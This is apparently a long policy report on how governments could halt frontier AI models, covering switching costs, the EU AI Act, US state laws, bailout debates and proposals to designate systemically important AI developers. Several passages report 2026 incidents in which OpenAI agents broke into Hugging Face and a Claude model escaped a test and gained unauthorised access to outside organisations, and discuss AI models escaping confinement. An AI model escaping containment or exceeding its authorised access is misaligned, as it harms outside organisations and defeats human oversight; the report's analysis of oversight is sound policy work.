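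Among programmers affiliated with an organisation, the estimated chance of publishing a new version fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered quickly. Their total activity showed no systematic change, and programmers without an affiliation showed no effect.

The same economists' *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, but they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, which may have been slowing them down.

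These results suggest that losing an AI tool did little harm to most programmers in 2023. However, they cover only the first days of a ban, and *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study comparing Italy with France and Portugal, notes that the earlier work does not measure longer-term effects. Programmers may have recovered quickly because they adapted, or because they found other ways to reach ChatGPT. More importantly, they were using a chatbot as an assistant and could still write code without it. A company that has handed whole tasks to AI agents may have no such fallback.

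*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) provides more recent evidence on individual workers, drawn from diaries that knowledge workers kept about going without language models. Diaries can show which tasks people struggle with, but a government can't use them to estimate the damage from switching off a model that runs a payment system.

### How long the Pentagon needed to leave Claude

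The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic gives a better idea of how long a large organisation needs to change suppliers. The department wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their military work.

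More than three months later, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude in its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September it was still moving classified work and expected to finish by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Even fast-tracked, the move would therefore take about seven months.

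The courts disagreed over the Pentagon's measures during the move. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin blocked the supply chain label and the wider campaign against Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A month later a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Doubt about the outcome may have slowed some of the work, though either ruling allowed the department to leave.

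Seven months is a poor estimate of how long an ordinary company would take to switch models, because it would not have to approve software for secret networks and may already have tried a rival model. The Pentagon could also have switched faster, because it was able to keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements. But it had advantages that most customers would lack, including a large budget, several rivals competing for the work and leaders who wanted to switch.

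Fable 5's customers had a much easier task because they could go back to an older Anthropic model. If the order had covered every Anthropic model, they would have had to switch to another company, as the Pentagon was doing, but without seven months to prepare. The Pentagon would have lost Claude in the middle of its move, so it would have had good reason to ask for an exemption or oppose the order, even though it was the department most eager to stop using Anthropic.

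## Existing AI law on withdrawing models and planning a shutdown

American officials relied on export law in June 2026 because no American AI statute let them withdraw a model. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission that power, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The power covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to those the Act classes as carrying systemic risk.

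### How the AI Act labels a model

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities. Under Article 52, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses this threshold, or after learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument.

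The Commission can also label a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five describe the model itself: its number of parameters (the values it learns in training), its training data, its training computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its performance on tests, including how independently it can act. The other two concern its use. One is its impact on the European market, which the Commission presumes is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use the model. The other is its number of registered end users.

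The label obliges the developer to evaluate the model, test it against attacks and report serious incidents, as Mehta (2026) explains in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. None of these duties concerns how customers would manage without the model.

### Danger and dependence

According to Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Regulators of banks and cloud companies instead start by asking what others would lose if a firm stopped operating.

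Suppose a developer trains a chemistry model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and licenses it to 60 research laboratories. The model is at four times the threshold, so the Commission presumes that it carries systemic risk, and a model that could help somebody design a chemical weapon may well deserve the label. But if the Commission withdrew it, 60 laboratories would lose a research tool and hardly anyone else would be affected, so the developer would get close to zero on a score like Basel's.

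Conversely, a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations might run the payment systems of 50 banks. Withdrawing it could stop payments across a country, but it would fall below the training threshold and have far fewer than 10,000 business users. The Commission could still label it a systemic risk after weighing all the criteria, but the developer would not have to report it.

Like ChatGPT's user count, the 10,000-user criterion measures reach more than dependence. The EU's Digital Services Act relies more directly on reach. Hacker and colleagues note that it applies its systemic-risk duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and they consider it better than the AI Act at identifying systemic risk.

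Mehta proposes a measure for AI that combines the two ideas by multiplying a model's training computation by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. With an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.01, the chemistry model would score 2 × 10²³. A general assistant with the same autonomy, half the training computation and a reach of 1 would score 10²⁵, 50 times as high. Mehta adds a minimum value for reach so that a highly capable model confined to a laboratory does not count as harmless.

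A government deciding whether to halt a model would need to assess the model's danger separately from how much people depend on it. Wide reach lets a dangerous model do more damage, which is a reason to stop it, but it also makes stopping it more disruptive. The AI Act's label helps officials judge how likely a disaster is and how much damage it would do, while a measure of dependence would help them estimate how disruptive a halt would be.

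### From a question to a recall

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can take several steps. It does not have to wait for one to fail before trying the next, except where stated in the table.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers | None beyond stating its reasons |
| Evaluation | Test the model itself or through independent experts | The information is insufficient, or a labelled model may pose a systemic risk |
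| Mitigation | Ask the developer to reduce the risk | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Market measures | Ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Interim measures | Order urgent steps, including keeping the model off the market | Risk of serious damage, and first signs of an infringement |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

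The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluating models under Article 92. It lets inspectors ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and every kind of access the developer's own staff have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what they test.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Despite the wording, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as a power to require these measures. Under Article 101 the Commission, unlike DORA's overseers, can fine a developer that refuses to carry them out.

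A large developer might still decide that refusing is cheaper, since the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. Suppose a developer earns €40 billion a year, including €5 billion from its main model in Europe. Its maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, about what it would lose in sales by withdrawing the model for three months. The Commission could presumably fine the developer again if it kept refusing, but the developer could ask the EU's Court of Justice to reduce or cancel each fine.

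Fines are also slow because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, the Commission would have to use interim measures, which it can order before it opens a case for a fine.

Those measures are the EU's quickest way of stopping a model, but they may be open to challenge, and they will remain its least certain way until a court decides. They appear in the procedural regulation rather than in the chapter of the Act that lists the Commission's powers over these models, and the Act authorised the Commission to write procedures for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that an order to take a model off the market goes beyond procedure. The Commission could answer that an urgent order is a faster way of using its power under Article 93.

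### The first investigations

The Commission began by asking selected developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright in September 2026, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October it convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

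In two such incidents that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews, that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, the office asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

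On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU.

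By then about five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. An investigation into a past failure can reasonably take that long, so the delay does not show how fast the Commission would act against a model that was still causing harm. The Commission's earlier dealings with Anthropic are not encouraging, though. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to the company's Mythos model for months before Anthropic agreed in June. The Commission could not yet impose fines then, but it can now fine a developer for blocking an evaluation, whatever the evaluation would have found.

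The United States might also retaliate if the Commission withdrew an American company's main model. President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under its competition rules for digital markets. The Commission would have to consider this risk even if every European customer had a substitute ready.

### Models that stay inside the company

The investigations may fail because the incidents began during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think this puts the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic out of the Commission's reach. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The people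 who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead treating the escapes as a failure by the companies to assess the risks of their internal research.

It is also unclear whether the law covers a developer that uses an unreleased model for its everyday work. Pistillo (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* and calls the question open. Developers rarely run a bare model internally, and instead build it into a system with tools and permissions. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argues that this step should count as placing the model on the market, which would bring internal use under the law.

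Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, supports arguments both for and against applying the rules to models used only inside a company. It would exempt a developer's own model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to any product and do not affect people's rights. But under the recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules, which suggests that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models. However, the recital also excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping.

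The last exclusion could matter most for the internal use that worries safety researchers, in which an unreleased model designs and trains its successor. The company can claim that this is solely research, so the law may not cover it. The law may still cover harmless internal uses, such as having the model review the company's contracts, because they are plainly not research.

Even if the Act does cover internal use, Article 93 would be poorly suited to halting it, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market. The Commission would probably have to describe the halt as a mitigation measure, which it can request only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. In Mehta's view, internal tools that a company never intends to sell remain largely outside any formal regime.

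### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. As Pistillo points out, it requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. They must publish a framework that explains how they do this and how they respond to critical safety incidents. They must also report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't give any official the power to order a developer to halt a model.

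New York's RAISE Act came closer to a ban. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewritten version dropped the ban. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers, will oversee the act. The department winds down failing insurers, but the act does not give it a similar power over AI developers.

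### What developers have promised

Without a legal duty to halt, much depends on the companies' own safety policies, which set capability thresholds at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Some thresholds concern a model's ability to do AI research. Pistillo quotes one that is met when a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

Anthropic had gone further by committing to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. The company argued that stopping alone while its rivals continued would not make anyone safer. That may well be true, and it is an argument for a public authority that can halt all the companies at once. Still, the new policy gives outsiders more information about the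 danger but removes the only promise to act on it. Mehta notes that researchers across the field have similarly built many tools for finding dangerous capabilities but far fewer ways to ensure that somebody acts on the findings.

SB 53 gives such promises some legal force because it requires a large developer to follow its published framework. But the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore promise to pause, then legally withdraw the promise as it neared the point where the promise applied.

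### A power to stop without a plan for the consequences

| Rule | Power to stop | Plan for the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes for models on the market, doubtful for internal use | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, though developers must publish how they respond to incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No, though developers must report incidents quickly |
| Developers' own policies | Only by the company's own choice | Nothing obliges a company to have one |

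None of these rules combines a power to stop a model with a plan for the consequences. The AI Act has the strongest power, but Article 93 does not require the Commission to find out who depends on a model before withdrawing it, or the developer to prepare its customers. The Commission must act proportionately, so it would have to consider the damage to customers, but it would be doing so for the first time in the middle of an emergency, as Swiss ministers did with Credit Suisse.

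The Act does offer one way to start earlier. If a developer under investigation offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. If investigated, OpenAI or Anthropic could offer to rehearse a complete halt of its internal agents and report how long it took. This should qualify because it would reduce the risk of another escape. A promise to help customers switch to a rival would be less likely to qualify, because it would make withdrawing the model less disruptive without making the model safer.

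## Bailouts and proposals to designate AI developers

The EU's AI Act lets officials take a model off the market, while politicians in the United States have mostly argued about whether to spend public money to keep an AI company running. The argument began in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. She cited AI's importance to the economy and the need to stay ahead of China, then backed away from the remark after a public outcry. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by Matthew Scherer for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, opens with this episode.

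### What a backstop would be worth

A backstop is a promise to cover lenders' losses, and it makes borrowing cheaper, as an expected rescue does for a large bank. Suppose lenders expect to lose 5% a year on $20 billion of a company's datacentre debt, so they would charge 9% interest. With a federal guarantee, they would charge only 4%. The guarantee saves the company $1 billion a year, and taxpayers take on an expected loss of the same size.

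The government could charge the company a $1 billion fee for such a guarantee, which would remove the subsidy. The company pays no fee for a rescue that lenders merely expect, so that expectation is worth more to it than an official guarantee at a fair price. Friar's retraction ended the request, but lenders could still hope for a rescue. Weeks later David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that AI-related investment made up half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk recession. Scherer interprets the two remarks as the start of a bailout campaign, though Sacks may only have been defending the administration's friendly policy towards AI.

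In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one plan OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic stayed out. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half, and that no law provided a way to do it. In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

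A gift of shares differs from a bailout because the value goes to the public. But the government would then lose money whenever it halted the company. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, and a halt that halved the company's value would cost the government about $21 billion. In the earlier example, a stop that cost $100 billion was worth ordering once the risk of a $10 trillion disaster exceeded 1%. If officials added the government's loss on its shares to that cost, they would wait until the risk reached 1.2%, or 3.1% if the public owned half of the company. However, a government with half the votes could order a halt as an owner, without a new law.

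### Who has lent the money

In testimony for the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, West (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on datacentres in the first quarter, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. Morgan Stanley analysts projected that the big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash, so they would need $1.5 trillion from outside sources.

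In *No AI company is too big to fail*, a Wall Street Journal article, Adam Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, writes that banks, private credit funds, insurers and pension funds are supplying much of the lending for AI projects. He adds that many of the loans run through special-purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to hold one project and its debts. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, by the think tank New Consensus, describes one such deal. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, borrowed $27 billion to build a datacentre, and Meta's rent for the building backs the loan. The debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet, although Meta would owe billions if it walked away.

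Private credit funds raise money from investors instead of depositors, but they also borrow from banks, so a bad loan can hurt people who didn't choose the risk. When Tricolor, a used-car seller that also made car loans, went bankrupt in September 2025, the banks JPMorgan Chase and Fifth Third lost money too.

Smaller infrastructure companies borrow against their AI chips, which creates another danger. Suppose a lender advances $60 against chips worth $100. If chip prices halve, the chips cover only $50 of the loan. The lender seizes and sells them, which pushes prices down further, and other lenders' loans are no longer fully covered either.

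Each of these debts also makes a deliberate halt more expensive, even if all the developer's customers have tested fallbacks. A developer under a six-month stop order would lose much of its income and might stop paying rent. A large cloud company could rent the space to another tenant, but a smaller landlord with one main tenant might default on its own loans.

### The case for a rescue and the case against

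Scherer divides the arguments for past bailouts into those based on importance, meaning that the company's collapse would do wide damage, and those based on worthiness, meaning that the company is basically sound but short of cash, or is the innocent victim of outside events. The 1971 rescue of the aircraft maker Lockheed rested almost purely on importance, because the government wanted to keep the largest US defence contractor in business.

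Supporters of public help for AI similarly argue that the United States is competing with China, and that if American developers collapsed, other countries and perhaps Americans themselves might come to depend on Chinese models. They also worry that a foreign buyer might acquire a failed developer's models cheaply. New Consensus shares this worry, although it opposes bailouts.

Scherer answers that AI's military value lies mainly in other kinds of systems, such as computer vision, while investors are funding chatbots and similar systems, which make too many errors for life-and-death decisions. Strategists at the US Army War College concluded from war games that growing reliance on AI agents would give the Army "a glass jaw", because commanders trust flawed output. If some military uses prove valuable, Scherer wants the government to fund research on them directly.

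Later events have weakened this part of the rebuttal. By May 2026 British authorities were warning that frontier models could hack better than a skilled human, and in June the US government used export law to block foreigners' access to two of them. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude in its classified systems.

But the technology can be indispensable even if its owners are not. In a bankruptcy, a new owner can take over the models and computers, and often the staff, while the shareholders lose their money. The strategic argument therefore supports a rescue only if there is no acceptable buyer, for example because several developers fail at once. Even then, the government could buy the assets and leave the investors with their losses.

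Scherer cites data suggesting that AI added little or nothing to American output in 2025, whereas Sacks had credited it with half of growth. Such estimates can differ widely because of imports. A $10 billion datacentre with $6 billion of imported chips adds $10 billion to investment but only $4 billion to output, since statisticians subtract the imports. Scherer concedes that a crash would probably bring a recession. In March 2026 eight technology companies made up 36% of the value of the S&P 500, and roughly 60% of Americans own shares. The report argues that the government should help the people hurt by a crash, not the companies.

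Opponents of a bailout disagree about how far an AI company's collapse would spread. Scherer thinks it would not spread the way a bank's does. AI developers have no depositors who can all withdraw on the same day. New Consensus expects losses to spread through private credit to the banks. Schiff also fears for the wider economy, and notes that AI companies lost $500 billion of market value in the first six days of a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia.

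Schiff wants Congress to declare now that it will not bail out the AI industry. House Democrats introduced a resolution to that effect in October 2026, under which failed AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, according to the media organisation More Perfect Union (2026). Schiff planned one for the Senate, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, went further in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) and asked Democrats to rule out public funds under any circumstances.

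A later Congress can break such declarations, a weakness economists see in every promise never to rescue a bank. Schiff's own history of 2008 shows how this happens. Senior officials called the trouble in the mortgage market contained, then begged for a bailout that members of both parties reluctantly approved during the crisis. Schiff also demands that regulators reduce the debt and risk at banks and pension funds before a crisis. This would do more, because it would change the choice that a future Congress faced.

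New Consensus points out that in an ordinary bankruptcy, a court-appointed trustee works for the creditors and may have neither the skill nor a reason to keep a hospital's AI service going. If bankruptcy would mean a sudden loss of service, the pressure for a bailout would return.

The meaning of "bailout" has also begun to broaden. Scherer's report adopts the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or legal duties. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) apply the word to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which they think contains many favours to the AI sector. Easier permits help healthy companies as much as failing ones, so a promise of "no bailouts" that covered them would be hard to define and even harder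 to keep.

### Why a developer might prefer to be hard to halt

These politicians and campaigners are all worried about financial moral hazard, but moral hazard can also arise when a developer expects never to be halted. Such a developer has little reason to spend money on making a halt safe, and the public bears the danger.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 billion a year on shutdown drills, controls that cut off its internal agents, and helping customers keep fallbacks. Without this preparation, a halt would cost the developer $50 billion, but it would be so disruptive for everyone else that officials would order one in only 1% of years. The developer's expected cost is therefore $500 million a year. With the preparation, a halt would cost it only $10 billion, but officials would be willing to order one in 10% of years. Its expected cost from halts would then be $1 billion a year, plus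 the $2 billion spent on preparation.

In this example, the developer loses $2.5 billion a year by becoming easier to halt, and would lose money even if the preparation were free. The probabilities are invented, but a company that is hard to halt gains from staying that way. Cautious customers may offset some of that gain by paying more for a service they can leave, and courts may offset some by making developers pay for damage their agents do.

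A resolution against bailouts would not remove an AI developer's incentive to become too important to switch off. A government could refuse to give a developer any money and still be afraid to halt its work, and a developer with no debt has the same incentive as one that borrowed heavily. Economists can look at the price of a bank's bonds for signs that investors expect a rescue, but this would not reveal the problem with AI developers, because lenders who think a developer will never be halted would see it as a safer borrower.

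### A council for technology companies

*Systemically Important Technology*, an article in the Texas Law Review, proposes that Congress create a Technology Stability Oversight Council modeled on the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Its members would be the heads of the Federal Reserve and of the agencies that deal with communications, consumer protection, cybersecurity and internet policy. The Treasury Secretary chairs the financial council, but the technology council's chair would not be a political appointee close to the president, to keep the council out of party politics.

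The council would designate companies by size, interconnectedness and substitutability. It would begin with a simple threshold, such as the number of users or the value of the client firms, then request information, then invite the company to argue its case. Regulators could map the links between firms to find the ones that many others rely on. A study by RAND, a research institute, mapped suppliers and customers and found that GoDaddy, which registers domain names, was among the most interconnected firms in the American economy. Google might escape designation despite its size, because people can switch to another search engine or map.

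A designated company would run an emergency drill once or twice a year for an unlikely but severe scenario, write a living will, and keep a reserve fund to pay for programmers and security experts in a crisis. The drill is the most useful of the three for AI, because a technology company can switch off part of its service and find out who is affected. A bank's stress test estimates the effects of a recession on paper.

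The article uses figures from 2021 and 2022, and its candidates for designation include cloud companies, Zoom and payment processors but not AI developers. They could be added, but the article's treatment of bailouts is harder to fix. It acknowledges that designation can look like a guarantee, but predicts that technology companies would gain little from this because no bailout could save a firm from a technical disaster. That is right about a disaster such as a crippling cyberattack, which money can't undo overnight. But a developer can also run out of cash, and since Friar's remark investors have had reason to think that the government might help. They could see a place on the council's list as confirmation.

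The article's main evidence that the American system works is that large banks came through the Covid-19 pandemic well. But none of the four non-bank companies was still designated by then, so the pandemic tested only the rules for banks. A technology council would copy the non-bank part of the system, which had lapsed.

The living will and the drill also would not prepare a company for an order to stop a working service. The living will would plan for the company's collapse, and the drill would test whether the service could survive a shock. Because the council would measure how much outsiders rely on a company, it would have no reason to list a laboratory that used its best model only for its own research.

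### Turning failed developers into public utilities

New Consensus wants the government to keep a failed AI company's services running and wipe out its owners' stakes. It, too, would create a Technology Stability Oversight Council to designate companies that hospitals, banks, energy suppliers or government agencies could not quickly replace. A new agency modelled on the FDIC would take over a failing designated company, remove its managers and keep it running. The company would then become a non-profit. A failed frontier developer would become a public research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a failed datacentre company would become a public supplier of computing.

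The price the government paid would exclude speculative future value. The government would value buildings and chips at what they could be sold for today, and would count patents and software only if they had already earned money. Suppose a developer spent $60 billion on datacentres that would now sell for $25 billion, owns $5 billion of proven software and owes $40 billion. Under this standard, it owes $10 billion more than it is worth, so the shareholders get nothing, whatever investors paid for the company a year before.

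To cover the cost, the government would tax high-end AI chips and very large training runs, and designated companies would pay premiums into a Digital Stability Fund, with the riskiest paying the most. This works well if one developer fails while the others prosper. But New Consensus expects a bubble to burst across the whole industry, and then the companies that are supposed to pay would be failing together. Unless the fund had been collecting for years, taxpayers would have to advance the money.

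The plan also protects lenders more than its language suggests. The government would take over a failed company's senior debts, those with the first claim to repayment. If all $40 billion of debt in the example were senior, the lenders could be repaid in full from $30 billion of assets and $10 billion of levies. Lenders who expected this would charge the developer too little interest for its risk, which is the financial moral hazard the plan is meant to end.

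The New Consensus proposal gives priority to continuity, which is its weakest point for anyone who might need to halt a model. New Consensus argues that these AI companies provide infrastructure that "cannot be allowed to simply 'die'". The new agency could forbid a failing developer to delete data or model weights. It could also override "kill switches", New Consensus's term for contracts or internal policies that require a company to destroy its data when it becomes insolvent.

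A ban on deletion need not prevent a shutdown, since staff can store a model's weights offline without running it. But a developer might have adopted a rule to destroy a dangerous model's weights because a thief or a careless successor could start it again. The agency could set that rule aside, and the proposal makes no exception for dangerous models. Failed developers' weights would also become public goods, which academic and non-profit researchers could use under safety protocols. A recall would then have to reach every research group with its own copy.

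The conversion might still make some halts easier. A public institute with no shareholders loses less by pausing, and New Consensus wants these institutes to concentrate on safety research. Designated companies would also have to keep technical documentation and plans for continuing important services, which would help customers switch providers. But a company would be converted only after it ran out of money, so a profitable developer with a dangerous model would carry on as before.

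### Mehta's tier for important AI institutions

Mehta's July 2026 proposal is the only one of the four that focuses on internal use. Developers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to specialist groups with prepared response plans. Separate scores would determine how tightly a developer must control each model. Laboratories whose failure or compromise would have the widest consequences would be classed as Systemically Important AI Institutions and face stricter requirements based on the whole company.

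Mehta proposes a version of the living will in which developers commit in advance to plans for safely interrupting or retiring dangerous models. The plans are supposed to reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis, as the banks' plans do. Mehta does not specify what a plan must contain, how fast a halt should be, or who would check.

The main score is the product already compared with the AI Act's criteria. Mehta calls it effective compute-at-risk, and it estimates how much harm a model could do if it pursued the wrong aims:

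score = training compute × autonomy × reach

The most independent system seen in the industry so far, with unrestricted tools, long tasks and broad network access, has an autonomy score of 1. Reach is the share of users and other systems that a model could affect, relative to the share for the most widely used model.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical Model X, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and is used by 400 researchers inside a developer's laboratory. Its autonomy is 0.70 because it has broad tools and persistent memory but can't release code by itself. Its reach is 0.15, higher than it would be based on its 400 users alone, because it writes to a system that feeds code into the company's products. The score is 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15, or about 3.2 × 10²⁵.

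The developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so Mehta gives each factor a range and uses the upper end. With autonomy at 0.85 and reach at 0.25, the score doubles to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the strictest tier. A company that hides information would therefore face tighter controls.

| Score | How Mehta calculates it | Model X | Illustrative level for the strictest tier |
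|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute-at-risk | Compute × autonomy × reach | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Begins at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Red-team hours | Hours of testing × independence × access | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment robustness | How consistently the model behaves safely under attack, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The developer's own staff did 1,200 of the 1,680 hours testers spent attacking Model X. Those hours count for only 360 because Mehta gives company staff an independence of 0.3. An outside contractor's 400 hours count for 196, and 80 hours by a government institute with limited access count for 32. Since Model X falls short on all three scores, the developer must isolate it from most networks, cut its connection to the product code until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and pay for more outside testing.

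Model X scores highly partly because it is connected to the company's products. A stronger model with no outside connections would be more worrying. Suppose Model Y took 10²⁷ operations to train and is as autonomous as any existing system, but works only for 500 researchers on a closed network. With a reach of 0.001, it would score 10²⁴, one-fiftieth of the strictest tier's threshold.

Mehta intends the minimum on reach for such cases but does not specify how high it should be. With a minimum of 0.01, Model Y would still fall well short of the strictest tier, and it would reach that tier only at 0.05. At or above that value, the minimum would matter more than anything the regulator had measured.

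The definition of reach makes a larger difference. If Model Y writes the training code for the next public model, it could affect everyone who later uses that model, so its reach could be close to 1. The score would then be about 10²⁷, a thousand times higher, with no change in the model or its permissions. Mehta suggests standard tables so that any trained evaluator would choose the same values. Those tables would have to specify whether a model's influence on its successors counts, which matters more than almost anything else in the formula for a laboratory that uses AI to build AI.

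The regulator would also update the score whenever a model's reach changed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working in isolation, so their reach would have been rated low until they broke out. Updating the score after an escape is too late to prevent it, so a regulator would have to rate a model by what it could reach if its confinement failed.

The paper acknowledges four limits to the banking analogy. Accountants can check a bank's capital against its books, but no accounts record a model's capability. Lenders and investors constantly reprice a bank's risk, but nobody does this for a laboratory's safety. AI can change in weeks, while credit cycles take years. A central bank can lend to a bank whose buffers fail, but no equivalent exists once a misaligned system has spread. Mehta also states the most damaging objection, that the scores are estimates built on estimates and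 could give false assurance. In response, the paper proposes testing and recalibrating the scores in exercises before anyone relies on them.

Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot in which the Commerce Department's export control bureau would receive the reports, but admits that the bureau has no mandate to require them. Mehta also worries that a government could use the reports to punish a laboratory that had fallen out of favour. The same bureau issued the June order against Anthropic, which makes that worry more concrete. The paper's safeguards include limits on how officials may use the data, court review of designations, and an expiry date unless the legislature renews the law.

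### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) avoids the threshold question by proposing rules for any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Model Y's reach would be irrelevant, because a developer able to train it would almost certainly be over the spending limit before anyone outside the company had heard of the model.

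They reached this position by considering SB 1047, a failed Californian bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Soon after the governor vetoed it in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reasoning for longer before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Counting the operations is also contentious, because regulators would have to decide whether to include the computing used to produce synthetic training data, or a training run that crashed and was restarted.

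Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a rule that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. Some risks, such as a stolen research secret or an employee who sabotages safety systems, don't come from any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug's maker can do little to make it more dangerous once it has left the factory. But a failure inside a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

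A spending test would also be harder to fight in court. MetLife could dispute the Council's judgement of its importance, but a developer could dispute little except its accounts. A developer might split its spending among several companies to avoid the test, but courts and bank regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and the split would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

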